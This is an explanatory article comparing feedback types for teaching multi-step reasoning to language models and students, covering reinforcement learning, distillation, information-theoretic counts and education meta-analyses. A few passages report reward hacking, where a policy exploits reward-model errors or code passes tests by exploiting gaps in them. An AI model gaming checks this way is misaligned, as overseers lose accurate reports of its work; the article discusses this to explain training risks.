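# Right-or-wrong signals, demonstrations and explanations in training multi-step reasoning

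## What kinds of feedback can a learner of multi-step problems receive?

Feedback is information about a learner's work that the learner can use to do better, such as a grade, a comment in the margin or a model answer on the blackboard. Psychologists have studied its effects since the early 1900s. *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2008) draws on more than a hundred publications from that research and defines formative feedback as information given to a learner to change their thinking or behaviour and so improve learning. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, also learn from feedback, and the people who train them choose among much the same forms.

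In a multi-step problem, each step of the solution builds on the ones before it, and one bad step can ruin the result. Writing a proof, a computer program or a travel plan is a multi-step problem, unlike recalling the capital of Peru. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) models the solution as a hidden sequence of L steps, each from a finite set of possible steps. The learner succeeds only by getting all L right.

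### One wrong line and four replies

Suppose a student has to solve 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4 and writes:

1. 5x − 10 = 3x + 4
2. 5x − 3x = 4 − 10
3. 2x = −6
4. x = −3

The right answer is 7. In line 2, the student moved the 10 across the equals sign without changing its minus sign to a plus. Lines 3 and 4 follow correctly from line 2.

A teacher can write only "wrong" at the bottom of the solution. This is a right-or-wrong signal, which indicates only whether the final result was correct. A computer stores it as 1 or 0. The student now knows that x is not −3, but the error could be in any of the four lines. A student whose two mistakes happened to cancel out would get full marks.

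A teacher with more time can mark every line. When the mark is a number, machine-learning researchers call it a process reward; a plainer name is step score. Line 1 gets a tick and line 2 gets a cross. Lines 3 and 4 are false statements about x but follow correctly from line 2, so two careful teachers could mark them differently.

The teacher could also write a note beside line 2: "Add 10 to both sides, so the right side is 4 + 10." This note is an explanation, which is feedback in words about where an attempt failed, why it failed, or what would have been better. Explanations vary a lot. "Look at line 2 again" gives only the location of the error, while a reminder that whatever happens to one side must happen to the other can also help the student with the next equation.

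Finally, the teacher can give the student a demonstration, a complete correct solution that goes from 5x − 10 = 3x + 4 through 5x − 3x = 4 + 10 and 2x = 14 to x = 7. The demonstration doesn't depend on what the student wrote, so the student has to find the line where the two solutions first differ.

Xu and colleagues analyse nearly the same four replies: whether all the steps are correct, the position of the first wrong step, a correction of that step, and the whole correct sequence. They prove that the richer replies can make learning exponentially faster than reward alone. Their right-or-wrong verdict is stricter than usual because it requires every step to be right, whereas a program that grades a language model's mathematics typically compares only the final answer with a key.

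### What "sparse" and "dense" run together

Machine-learning researchers often classify feedback as sparse or dense. *On-Policy Distillation*, an account of one training method by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of a model that wrongly answers "21" to an arithmetic question. Training on the verdict makes that attempt less probable, but the model does not learn whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made a calculation error. This signal is sparse, whereas a score on every word would be dense. The two terms conflate what information the feedback contains, how often it comes and whose solution it concerns, which can vary separately.

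Feedback can give a verdict, a correction or a reason. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey of ways to teach robots and software agents, separate evaluative feedback, which rates an action, from corrective feedback, which also gives the right action. Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues (2023), in *LLF-Bench*, a set of tasks for testing whether AI systems learn from comments, distinguish three types of feedback: how well the learner is doing, what to do in future, and why past behaviour was good or bad. They object to numerical reward because it reduces everything a teacher wants to convey to one value. A finer scale does not help much, because a learner who gets six out of ten still can't tell from the score what to write in line 2 of a solution.

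Feedback also varies in how often it comes, which is separate from what it contains. A learner might get a tick or cross on every line, or a single paragraph at the end of the exercise that can include a correction and a reason. The difference in frequency is large for language models, since one solution can run to thousands of words. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a verdict on the whole attempt carries a fixed amount of information however long the attempt was. Psychologists also distinguish immediate from delayed feedback, but this refers to how much time passes before the feedback arrives, so homework returned after a week with a note on every line is delayed but still frequent.

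Feedback also differs in whose solution it concerns. An attempt (machine-learning papers say "rollout") is one full solution that the learner produces. Training is on-policy when it uses the learner's own attempts and off-policy when it uses someone else's solutions. Thinking Machines Lab compares on-policy learning from verdicts to playing chess without a coach. The player gets one result for each game they play, but isn't told which move lost. Watching a grandmaster is off-policy, and it shows a novice excellent moves, but in positions that a novice rarely reaches. In the algebra example, the teacher's sheet never contains "4 − 10", so the learner gets no practice in noticing that slip and recovering from it.

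Thinking Machines Lab classifies training on demonstrations as off-policy and dense, reinforcement learning as on-policy and sparse, and its own method as on-policy and dense. This classification is useful, but it uses "dense" for two kinds of feedback. A demonstration supplies the right next word at every point of the teacher's solution. In the company's method, a stronger model scores every word of the learner's solution but does not write a correction.

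### The psychologists' names for the same forms

Research on human learners has its own terms for these kinds of feedback, which Shute arranged roughly from simplest to most complex. Verification, or knowledge of results, is only a judgment of right or wrong. Knowledge of the correct response means giving the student only the right answer, such as "the answer is 7." Error flagging marks where a mistake is without correcting it. Elaborated feedback explains why a response was right or wrong, and includes comments on the particular answer, a diagnosis of the misconception behind it, hints, and teaching the topic again. Shute took the basic split between verification and elaboration from a 1989 review by Kulhavy and Stock.

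| Form | What it says | How often | Whose solution | Name in psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong signal | Verdict | Once, at the end | Learner's | Verification, knowledge of results |
| Step score | Verdict | At each step | Learner's | Error flagging (nearest match) |
| Explanation | Place, correction or reason | Varies | Learner's | Elaborated feedback |
| Demonstration | The correct steps | At each step | Teacher's | Worked example |

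Two of the matches are loose. Knowledge of the correct response has no row because language-model training rarely gives the learner the correct answer as feedback. Instead, a program compares the attempt with the answer key and passes on a 1 or a 0. Shute classes worked examples as hints, which avoid giving away the correct answer. That makes sense if the example solves a similar problem rather than the student's own, but a demonstration for a language model usually solves the same problem the model is working on.

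Machine learning also lacks agreed terms, according to Najar and Chetouani. "Feedback" means ratings in some papers and corrections in others, and a few papers call demonstrations "advice". Najar and Chetouani use "demonstration" when the teacher must perform the task and "advice" when the teacher need not. Usage differs even between papers that share authors. Xu and colleagues use "explanation" for the number of the first wrong step alone, which Shute would call error flagging. In an earlier paper, Cheng and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Xu's paper, use "explanation" only for reasons.

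### How each form changes a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process. The rule that gives these probabilities is the model's policy. The numbers that make up the rule are its weights, and lasting learning means changing them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the general terms of reinforcement learning to language models, with the prompt as the situation, the response as the action, and the policy as the probability of each response given the prompt.

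Models learn from demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning. The trainer gives the model the problem and the correct solution up to some point, then adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model assigns to the next token in the solution. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gave the plus sign in "4 + 10" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6; for a token given a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.1. Training therefore adjusts the model most strongly for tokens to which it assigned a low probability. Good demonstrations are expensive to write, as Liu and colleagues note, and for qualities such as tone there may be no single correct response to imitate.

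Scores work through reinforcement learning, which needs no correct solution to copy. The model writes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable. In REINFORCE, an early algorithm that Najar and Chetouani describe, the adjustment for each step is

change in weights ∝ G × ∇ ln π(step | situation)

where π is the policy, the gradient ∇ ln π is the direction in which to move the weights so that this step becomes more probable, and G is the total score from that step onward. When the only score arrives at the end, and later rewards count as much as early ones, G is the same number for every step of the attempt. Trainers commonly subtract an average score first, so that failures come out negative.

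Applied to the student's algebra, this rule makes all four lines less probable, including line 1, which was right. Repetition corrects this. Over many attempts, line 1 appears in successes as well as failures, so the increases and decreases in its probability largely cancel, whereas "4 − 10" appears almost only in failures. Working out which steps caused a success or a failure is called the credit assignment problem, which the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described in 1961. An explanation or a reliable step score gives the learner part of this information, while a learner with only a right-or-wrong signal has to infer it from the statistics of many attempts.

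Training on scores usually includes a brake as well. Liu and colleagues give the standard goal as making

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

as large as possible. Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, E is the average over prompts and responses, and KL measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it was before this stage. The positive number β sets how much such drift costs.

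Explanations can help a language model without changing its weights. The model reads a comment in its prompt and tries again, and the benefit lasts as long as the comment stays there. Cheng and colleagues built tasks for this kind of learning, in which the system writes poems, finds its way through rooms or moves a robot arm, and receives comments while the numerical reward stays hidden. Xu and colleagues describe how a learner could use a comment with no score attached. It keeps a list of hypotheses about the task and strikes out those that the comment contradicts. In their example, a player guesses coin tosses without knowing whether the chance of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the player guesses heads and hears "miss", all three values remain possible. If the reply adds that the coin seems to favour tails, 0.5 looks wrong. The method requires a learner that can interpret comments, which did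 not exist for most of the history of machine learning.

Storing what an explanation teaches in a model's weights takes a further stage of training. The model can use the explanation to revise its attempt, and the trainer can then fine-tune it on the corrected solution, which turns the explanation into a demonstration. In self-distillation, the model predicts each token with the explanation in its prompt, and is then trained to assign similar probabilities without it.

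On-policy distillation, as described by Thinking Machines Lab, combines elements of both approaches. The learner writes the attempt, and a stronger model evaluates each token. The penalty for a token is larger the more probable it was for the learner relative to the stronger model. In one example, the learner treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. The tokens that begin the misguided phrases receive heavy penalties. The wrong final answer receives almost none because it is predictable from the preceding text, so this scoring rule would barely penalize lines 3 and 4 of the algebra. Developers now combine these kinds of training. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists three recent families of language models, Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, as using on-policy distillation, and treats it as a complement to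 supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on outcomes.

### Why programs came to do the grading

Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and that model then scores the attempts. According to Liu and colleagues, the policy may learn to exploit the reward model's errors without getting better. This is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal in a way its designers did not want.

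For some tasks, a verifier can replace the reward model. A verifier is a program or model that checks a result, for example by comparing it with an answer key, running unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected one) or using a proof checker. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this approach. The model being trained receives a fixed positive reward if the verifier finds its answer correct, and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* cites earlier work that did the same for mathematics alone, and *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) also traces the approach to DeepSeekMath, another 2024 project.

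The appeal of checking answers with a program is largely practical. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook of lessons from this kind of training, observes that a program returns the same score every time, immediately and with almost no computation, because there is no second model to run. Trainers also know exactly what they are rewarding, which makes it easier to find out why a training run went wrong. Mathematics and code suit the method because a machine can easily check answers and run tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games with a winner. Open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, and *What Broke & Why* still sees a role for learned reward models there.

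How far a program protects against reward hacking is less settled. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues that, without a learned reward model to exploit, the only remaining danger is a solution that passes the check without being correct, such as code that exploits gaps in the tests. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* counts hand-designed reward functions among those that tend to be vulnerable. The two views may be closer than they look, because the danger the guide admits covers many cases. For example, checking against an answer key rewards a derivation of x = 7 in which two errors cancel just as it rewards a sound one.

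## How much does each kind of feedback tell the learner?

A verifier can grade attempts easily, but a learner told only whether each attempt is right or wrong may need a very large number of them. Xu and colleagues analyzed the difficulty of finding a hidden solution of L steps, with n options for each step. Their measure of difficulty grows as n^L if the learner is told only whether the whole solution is right, as n × L if the learner is told which step went wrong first, and as L if the learner is also given the correction for that step. With a demonstration, it stays constant however long the solution is.

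### A search through 10,000 solutions

Suppose the solution has four steps with ten options each, giving 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 candidates, only one of which is right. The learner starts with no reason to prefer any candidate, remembers all the feedback it gets, and never tries a candidate it has already ruled out.

With a right-or-wrong signal, each failure rules out one of the 10,000 candidates. The right candidate is equally likely to be anywhere in the order the learner tries them, so finding it takes an average of (1 + 10,000) / 2, or about 5,000, attempts.

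If the teacher names the first wrong step, the learner can work out the steps in order. Marking step 1 wrong rules out the 1,000 candidates that begin with that option. The right option is equally likely to come anywhere from first to tenth in the order the learner tries them, so on average 4.5 wrong options come before it. The same is true of the other three steps, so the learner fails 4 × 4.5 = 18 times on average before succeeding, which makes 19 attempts in total.

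If the teacher also corrects the first mistake, the learner permanently fixes one step after each failed attempt. It guesses each of the four steps wrong nine times in ten, so it can expect 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 failures before it succeeds, or 4.6 attempts in total. After a demonstration, it copies the solution and needs one attempt.

Step scores are not in Xu and colleagues' main comparison, but they can be applied to the same puzzle. If the learner gets a tick or a cross on each of the four steps, it can test one option per step in each attempt, and it finishes when it has found the last correct option. The chance of finding all four within k attempts is (k/10)⁴, so the average is about 8.5 attempts. This assumes that the marks are always right and that each step can be marked independently of the others, which was not true of the algebra example.

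### What the general measure counts

Xu and colleagues call their measure the transfer eluder dimension. It is the length of the longest series of attempts in which each could still teach the learner something about the reward. An attempt can do this if two hypotheses about the task both fit the feedback so far but predict clearly different rewards for that attempt. If the dimension is small, the learner needs only a little feedback to learn what it needs to know about the reward. The measure adapts the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learners that observe rewards directly.

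In the four-step puzzle, the hypotheses are the 10,000 possible answers. After one "wrong", 9,999 still fit. The next candidate is right under one of them and wrong under all the others, so trying it can still teach the learner something. This can continue through the whole list. After a demonstration, only one hypothesis fits, so further attempts teach the learner nothing new. The proofs give upper limits of n^L, n × L + 1, L and 1 informative attempts, or 10,000, 41, 4 and 1 for this puzzle. These limits don't exactly match the averages above because they cover the worst case and count informative attempts.

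The guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- The truth is among the learner's hypotheses, and the learner can work out from any hypothesis what reward each attempt would get.
- The learner can interpret the feedback, meaning that it can tell whether a comment on an attempt is consistent with a given hypothesis.
- The feedback is unbiased. It may contain errors, but on average no false hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

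If the teacher marks step 1 as the first error when the learner had it right, the learner in the puzzle crosses out the correct option, works through the other nine and never finds the solution. The method that Xu and colleagues analyse tolerates some mistakes, because it keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback nearly as well as the best one does. But a teacher who is wrong in the same direction every time would mislead that method too. Feedback that the learner can't connect to the task, such as random text, makes the dimension infinite.

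Under these assumptions, Xu and colleagues also prove that if the learner can recover the reward from the feedback, learning from that feedback is never harder, by their measure, than learning from the reward alone. This is reassuring but unsurprising, since the learner could always ignore the rest of the feedback.

They turned the theory into a procedure called HELiX, which works through prompts and does not change a model's weights. A language model writes several hypotheses that fit the feedback so far and proposes the best move under each. A model then scores every move under every hypothesis. If one move is best under all of them, HELiX plays it, and otherwise it plays the move with the highest score under any hypothesis. The theoretical version has a limit on its regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best action every time. Over T attempts, regret grows no faster than about

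T^(3/4) × √(transfer eluder dimension)

multiplied by a factor for the number of distinguishable hypotheses. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, HELiX earned more reward than the same model, a 2024 version of Claude, did when prompted for one line of thought and one move. HELiX also does much more computation per move. The main comparison was between two ways of using feedback, so it doesn't test the ranking of the four kinds.

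The dimension can also overstate how hard a task is. Suppose the feedback always names the best action, while the rewards of all the other actions could be anything. The dimension is infinite because the learner can never determine those rewards, but the learner only has to take the recommended action. Xu and colleagues use this case to show that the dimension is not a lower limit on difficulty. A high value means that their guarantee is weak, but another method might still learn quickly. This hardly matters for the right-or-wrong signal in the puzzle, because the direct count also gives thousands of attempts.

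### Counting the feedback in bits

Information theory offers another way to compare the replies. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one solution out of 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits.

A right-or-wrong signal can carry at most one bit, and it carries that much only when the learner succeeds half the time. If the chance of success is p, the average information in the verdict is

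H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For the first attempt in the puzzle, p is 0.0001, so the two terms are 0.0001 × 13.3 = 0.00133 and 0.9999 × 0.000144 = 0.00014. The total is about 0.0015 bits. The learner was almost certain to fail, so it gains very little information from learning that it did. Later verdicts carry more information because fewer candidates remain. Over the whole search, the average is 13.3 bits divided by 5,000 attempts, or about 0.0027 bits per attempt.

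The same calculation works for the other replies. Before the first attempt, the chance that the first error is at step 1 is 0.9, at step 2 0.09, at step 3 0.009 and at step 4 0.0009. Naming the step conveys about 0.52 bits on average, about 350 times as much as the verdict.

| Reply to an attempt | Growth of Xu and colleagues' measure | Average attempts in the puzzle | Bits in the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
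| Right or wrong | n^L | 5,000 | 0.0015 |
| Number of the first wrong step | n × L | 19 | 0.52 |
| Tick or cross on every step | no general figure | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Correction of the first mistake | L | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Demonstration | constant | 1 | 13.3 |

### The argument that reinforcement learning is inefficient

In 2025, John Schulman used a count like this to explain an experimental result in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. It replaces each weight matrix W with W + γBA, where γ is a constant and B and A together contain far fewer numbers than W. The add-on's rank determines how many numbers B and A contain. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, training an add-on of rank 1, the smallest possible, worked as well as training all the weights.

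The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning gives the model little information to store. The run on one dataset used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. That makes 320,000 right-or-wrong verdicts, each carrying at most one bit, while the rank-1 add-on for that model has about 3 million parameters. Supervised fine-tuning provides information roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so if an attempt has thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning provides about a thousand times less information per token.

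In a REINFORCE update, the score multiplies a gradient that depends only on the attempt and the current policy, so the learner could compute that gradient without any feedback. However many weights the training changes, the update therefore can't carry more information about the reward than the score does, which is about one bit for a right-or-wrong signal.

Thinking Machines say the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE, since a learner that also trained itself to predict what it observes could get more from each attempt. They also say the limit is a maximum, and a policy that never succeeds at the start learns nothing because every attempt gets the same score.

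Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more pessimistic. Ord compared reinforcement learning with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. He estimated that each token provides at most about 16 bits early in pretraining and perhaps 3 bits later, when the model can already predict much of the text. A reasoning model might write 10,000 tokens before it gets a verdict, so the verdict provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guessed that an attempt might use a million tokens. He concluded that the shift to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

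Ord had to reconcile this with the obvious success of reasoning models. He guessed that reinforcement learning deepens a model's ability in the tasks developers choose to train on but does little to broaden it. Pretraining had given models many abilities that nobody planned for, and he expected fewer such surprises from then on.

In a later essay, *How Well Does RL Scale*, he estimated that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more computing in pretraining, would take about a million times more in reinforcement learning. He thought this fitted with how little information a verdict carries. The research organisation Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

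The two essays are also less closely connected than they seem. If each unit of computing always yielded a ten-thousandth as much information, training would need 10,000 times as much computing to reach each level, but each further doubling would help as much as before. Returns would shrink only if the gap widened during training, which could happen if attempts keep getting longer.

### Are a few bits enough?

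Ord himself raised the main objection, which is that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment matters very little. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, uses this difference to explain why models often improve noticeably within ten steps of reinforcement learning. Each step in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, used 512 attempts, so ten such steps would supply at most 5,120 bits. The essay argues that these few bits all concern success at the task, while most of what a model gets from pretraining concerns which word comes next.

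The essay supports this by comparing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts. Fine-tuning works less well, even though it computes a penalty on every token, and the essay takes this as a case of more bits giving a worse result. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information they carry about the task is which attempts passed. This kind of fine-tuning therefore also gets at most one bit per attempt, and the comparison is not between a method that gets many bits and one that gets few.

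A better test uses demonstrations from an outside source. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) scaled LoRA down to train only 13 parameters in a model with about 7 billion weights. They trained it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using either supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations or reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong signal on four attempts per problem. Before this training, the model scored 76%. With 13 parameters, reinforcement learning raised the score to 91% and fine-tuning raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. Fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

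Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to how easily the model can separate signal from noise. A demonstration contains the method along with the author's phrasing and layout, without marking which parts matter, so the model has to store all of it. When the model makes several attempts at one problem, the features that lead to success appear repeatedly in high-scoring attempts, and the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

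The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training supplied up to 90,000 verdicts, from 7,500 problems with four attempts each on three passes through the data. A 208-bit change was enough for a gain of 15 percentage points, which suggests that the model already had most of the ability it needed. Part of the gain may come from things like answer format rather than better mathematics, since the same paper lists 88.2% for the untrained model on the same problems in a different set-up. The gains on harder problems are less easy to explain that way. With 13 parameters, the average over six benchmarks, including GSM8K, rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Morris and colleagues also note that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

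Feedback that carries little information can still lead to a large improvement. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, considers a researcher who trains eight models without any correctness feedback and then keeps the best one. The choice adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but even one bit can be enough to select a perfect candidate over a poor one.

### A learner that doesn't start from nothing

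The puzzle makes a right-or-wrong signal look especially weak because its learner guesses blindly, whereas a pretrained model strongly favours some options. Suppose the model gives the right option at each step a probability of 0.8 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. Its most probable solution is then correct with a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and a verdict on that solution carries 0.98 bits on average. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, a demonstration carries about 5.4 bits. That is between five and six times as much information as a verdict, compared with some 9,000 times as much for the blind learner.

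This is why developers pretrain first, and critics and defenders of reinforcement learning mostly agree on the point. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts that reinforcement learning can't supply all the bits needed to learn a language from scratch, and that it works only when the base model already succeeds sometimes. That condition is harder to meet on longer tasks. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.8 completes 40 such steps about once in 7,500 attempts, so a right-or-wrong signal tells it almost nothing on most attempts. A demonstration still shows every step of a long task, though errors can build up when a model copies a long solution.

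Information from other tasks can also shorten the search. In *Verification with Transfer*, Yueksel (2026) studied a learner that can check whole answers and solve related, easier problems. Without related problems, a learner facing M equally likely answers needs M − 1 checks to be sure of success, or 9,999 in the puzzle. Each well-chosen bit of information from related problems halves the number of checks, so five bits would leave about 312.

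Yueksel also found that learners don't always use the information they get. A small neural network received enough information from related problems to narrow down a target answer. It used all of that information when the underlying puzzle had 5 hidden dimensions and none of it when there were 11, within the training allowed. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit (2021)* had already made the general point that efficient use of data depends on what information an agent seeks and retains.

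### Solving this problem and solving the next one

The puzzle has one hidden solution, and the learner is finished once it finds it. Training is meant to produce success on new problems, where the table's ranking is much less secure. A demonstration scores best partly because copying it always solves the puzzle. If the next problem had an unrelated solution, the 13.3 bits would not help the learner solve it. Xu and colleagues sketch an extension in which the best action changes with the situation, but the figures in their table are for a single fixed solution.

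When problems do share a rule, it matters whether the feedback identifies the rule. The teacher's demonstration for 5x − 10 = 3x + 4 contains the line 5x − 3x = 4 + 10. A student could conclude that plain numbers get added when they cross the equals sign. That rule fits the demonstration but gives the wrong result for 5x + 10 = 3x + 4, where the right side should be 4 − 10. A right-or-wrong verdict on the second equation would at least alert the student to the mistake. The explanation "add 10 to both sides" adds nothing to the demonstration if the student only wants the answer to the first equation, which is 7. For the second equation, the explanation is more useful than the demonstration, provided the student understands why the 10 was added.

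## What helps people learn multi-step solutions?

Students can't make thousands of attempts at one exercise, so telling them only whether an answer is right or wrong should teach them little, and experiments roughly confirm this. *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students' learning outcomes* (Van der Kleij et al., 2015) combined 40 studies in which a computer responded to students' answers. The average effect size was 0.05 for telling students whether they were right or wrong, 0.32 for giving the correct answer, and 0.49 for elaborated feedback, such as an explanation.

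An effect size expresses the difference between two groups relative to the ordinary spread of scores:

d = (average with feedback − average in the comparison group) / standard deviation

On an exam with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, about two-thirds of students score between 45 and 75. An effect size of 0.49 would raise the average to about 67, while an effect size of 0.05 would raise it by less than one point.

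The 70 effects in this meta-analysis ranged from −0.78 to 2.29, so some feedback left students worse off. Elaborated feedback had its clearest advantage in higher-order learning, where students apply or reason with what they have learned. Effects were also larger in mathematics than in science, social science or languages. Both findings suggest that explanations should help with multi-step problems.

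Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) did a broader analysis in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, using 994 effects from 435 studies with about 61,000 participants. The average effect size was 0.55, but this included some values they found hard to believe. One earlier review of music as a reward for learning had reported an effect size of 11.98. Without the 35 most extreme values, the average fell to 0.48. Even then, sampling error could not explain about 83% of the variation between effects. In the full set, 17% of the effects were negative.

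The type of feedback accounted for part of this variation. The table's last column shows the percentage of learners with feedback who would score above the comparison group's average if scores followed a bell curve. With no effect, it would be 50%.

| Meta-analysis | Feedback | Effect size | Learners above comparison average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Kleij and colleagues | Right or wrong | 0.05 | 52% |
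| Van der Kleij and colleagues | Correct answer | 0.32 | 63% |
| Van der Kleij and colleagues | Elaborated | 0.49 | 69% |
| Wisniewski and colleagues | Reward or punishment | 0.24 | 59% |
| Wisniewski and colleagues | Corrective | 0.46 | 68% |
| Wisniewski and colleagues | High-information | 0.99 | 84% |

The 0.99 reflects more than the value of adding an explanation, because Wisniewski and colleagues reserved the high-information category for feedback that also helped learners manage their own attention, emotions or motivation. Their "corrective" category mixes right-or-wrong signals with correct answers, so it can't be used to tell how weak those signals are alone. The breakdown also rests on only 319 effects and compares different studies, which may have differed in many ways besides the feedback.

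Controlled studies found an average effect of feedback of 0.42. Studies that tested the same students before and after averaged 0.63, probably because that figure also includes whatever else the students learned in between. Journal articles reported larger effects than dissertations, which suggests that disappointing results often stay unpublished.

A right-or-wrong signal may still be better than no feedback. Brummer, de Boer and colleagues (2024), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors*, found an average effect of 0.41 across 116 uses of digital feedback and concluded that even simple verification beats no feedback. That conclusion is compatible with an effect of 0.05 if the benefit of verification is small. It would be surprising if the signal never helped, since a student who learns that an answer is wrong can at least recheck it.

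### Studying a worked example

Other experiments test what students learn from demonstrations. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used this puzzle in *Retrieval practice may not benefit mathematical word-problem solving*: Grass grows in a pasture at a steady rate. The pasture can feed 10 cows for 20 days or 15 cows for 10 days. How long can it feed 25 cows?

A worked example takes the student through the steps:

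1. Let one cow eat one unit of grass a day. Ten cows eat 200 units in 20 days, and fifteen cows eat 150 units in 10 days.
2. The extra 10 days therefore produced 50 units of grass, or 5 a day.
3. In 20 days the pasture grew 100 of the 200 units, so it held 100 units at the start.
4. Twenty-five cows eat 25 units a day while 5 grow back. The stock shrinks by 20 a day and lasts 5 days.

One test question was about a leaking ship. Twelve people can empty it in 3 hours, or five people in 10, and the student has to work out how many people could do it in 2 hours. The same steps give 17, but the student has to recognize that the water leaking in corresponds to the growing grass.

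The classic experiments on worked examples used algebra. In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985), Sweller and Cooper had some students study worked examples and others solve conventional problems. Studying the examples took much less time, and the students who did so went on to solve similar problems faster and with fewer mathematical errors. This result, called the worked-example effect, surprised people who thought that students learn problem solving by solving problems. But the advantage held only for problems with the same structure as the examples, so the experiments gave no evidence of wider transfer.

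Sweller explained the effect with cognitive load theory, which is based on the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. A novice who doesn't know the method has to search for it by comparing the current equation with the goal, thinking of possible moves, and keeping track of what they have already tried. They may find the answer this way but have little capacity left to notice why the successful moves worked. An example removes the search, so the student can concentrate on how the steps fit together.

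Later research supports a worthwhile benefit from worked examples. In *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) combined 55 studies and found an average effect of 0.48. This is almost the same as the figure for elaborated feedback, but the two figures can't show whether demonstrations help more than explanations. The worked-example studies mostly compare studying solutions with solving problems, while the feedback studies compare different responses to a student's answer.

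Solving a similar problem after each worked example may help less than teachers expect. Huang and colleagues assigned 120 university students to study four worked examples, to alternate worked examples with full problems, or to alternate worked examples with ones missing the last step. Half the students took a test the same day, and the other half took it a week later. Average scores ranged from 3.35 to 4.11 out of 6, with no reliable difference between the three methods. Practice at solving problems also didn't help in a later experiment that added feedback. But the first experiment had only 20 students per group, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage.

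### When examples stop helping

A student who has mastered the pasture problem gains little from reading the solution again. In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples*, Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001) followed trade apprentices as they gained experience. The apprentices learned more from worked examples at first, but this advantage disappeared with training, and eventually they learned more from solving problems. This is the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps novices stops helping skilled learners or even hinders them.

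According to cognitive load theory, skilled learners have already stored the method as a single pattern. Reading each step takes attention but teaches them nothing new, and they may also have to reconcile the written solution with their own. Solving a new problem gives them practice in recalling the method and choosing when to use it.

Reading can also make a student overconfident. Reinhard, Weissgerber and Wenzel (2019), in *Performance Expectancies Moderate the Effectiveness of More or Less Generative Activities*, describe how information that is easy to follow can make learners think they could reproduce it later. Attempting a problem exposes that mistake. This implies that teachers should show complete solutions early and then remove steps as the student improves. The right time to remove them differs from student to student, which is hard to accommodate in a fixed course.

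### Explaining the solution to oneself

Students can learn very different amounts from the same worked example. In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues asked students to think aloud while they studied worked examples in mechanics. The students who later solved more problems had said more about why each step followed, when it would apply and how it related to the principles in the textbook. In doing so, they supplied some of the reasons that worked examples typically leave out. They also noticed more often when they hadn't understood something.

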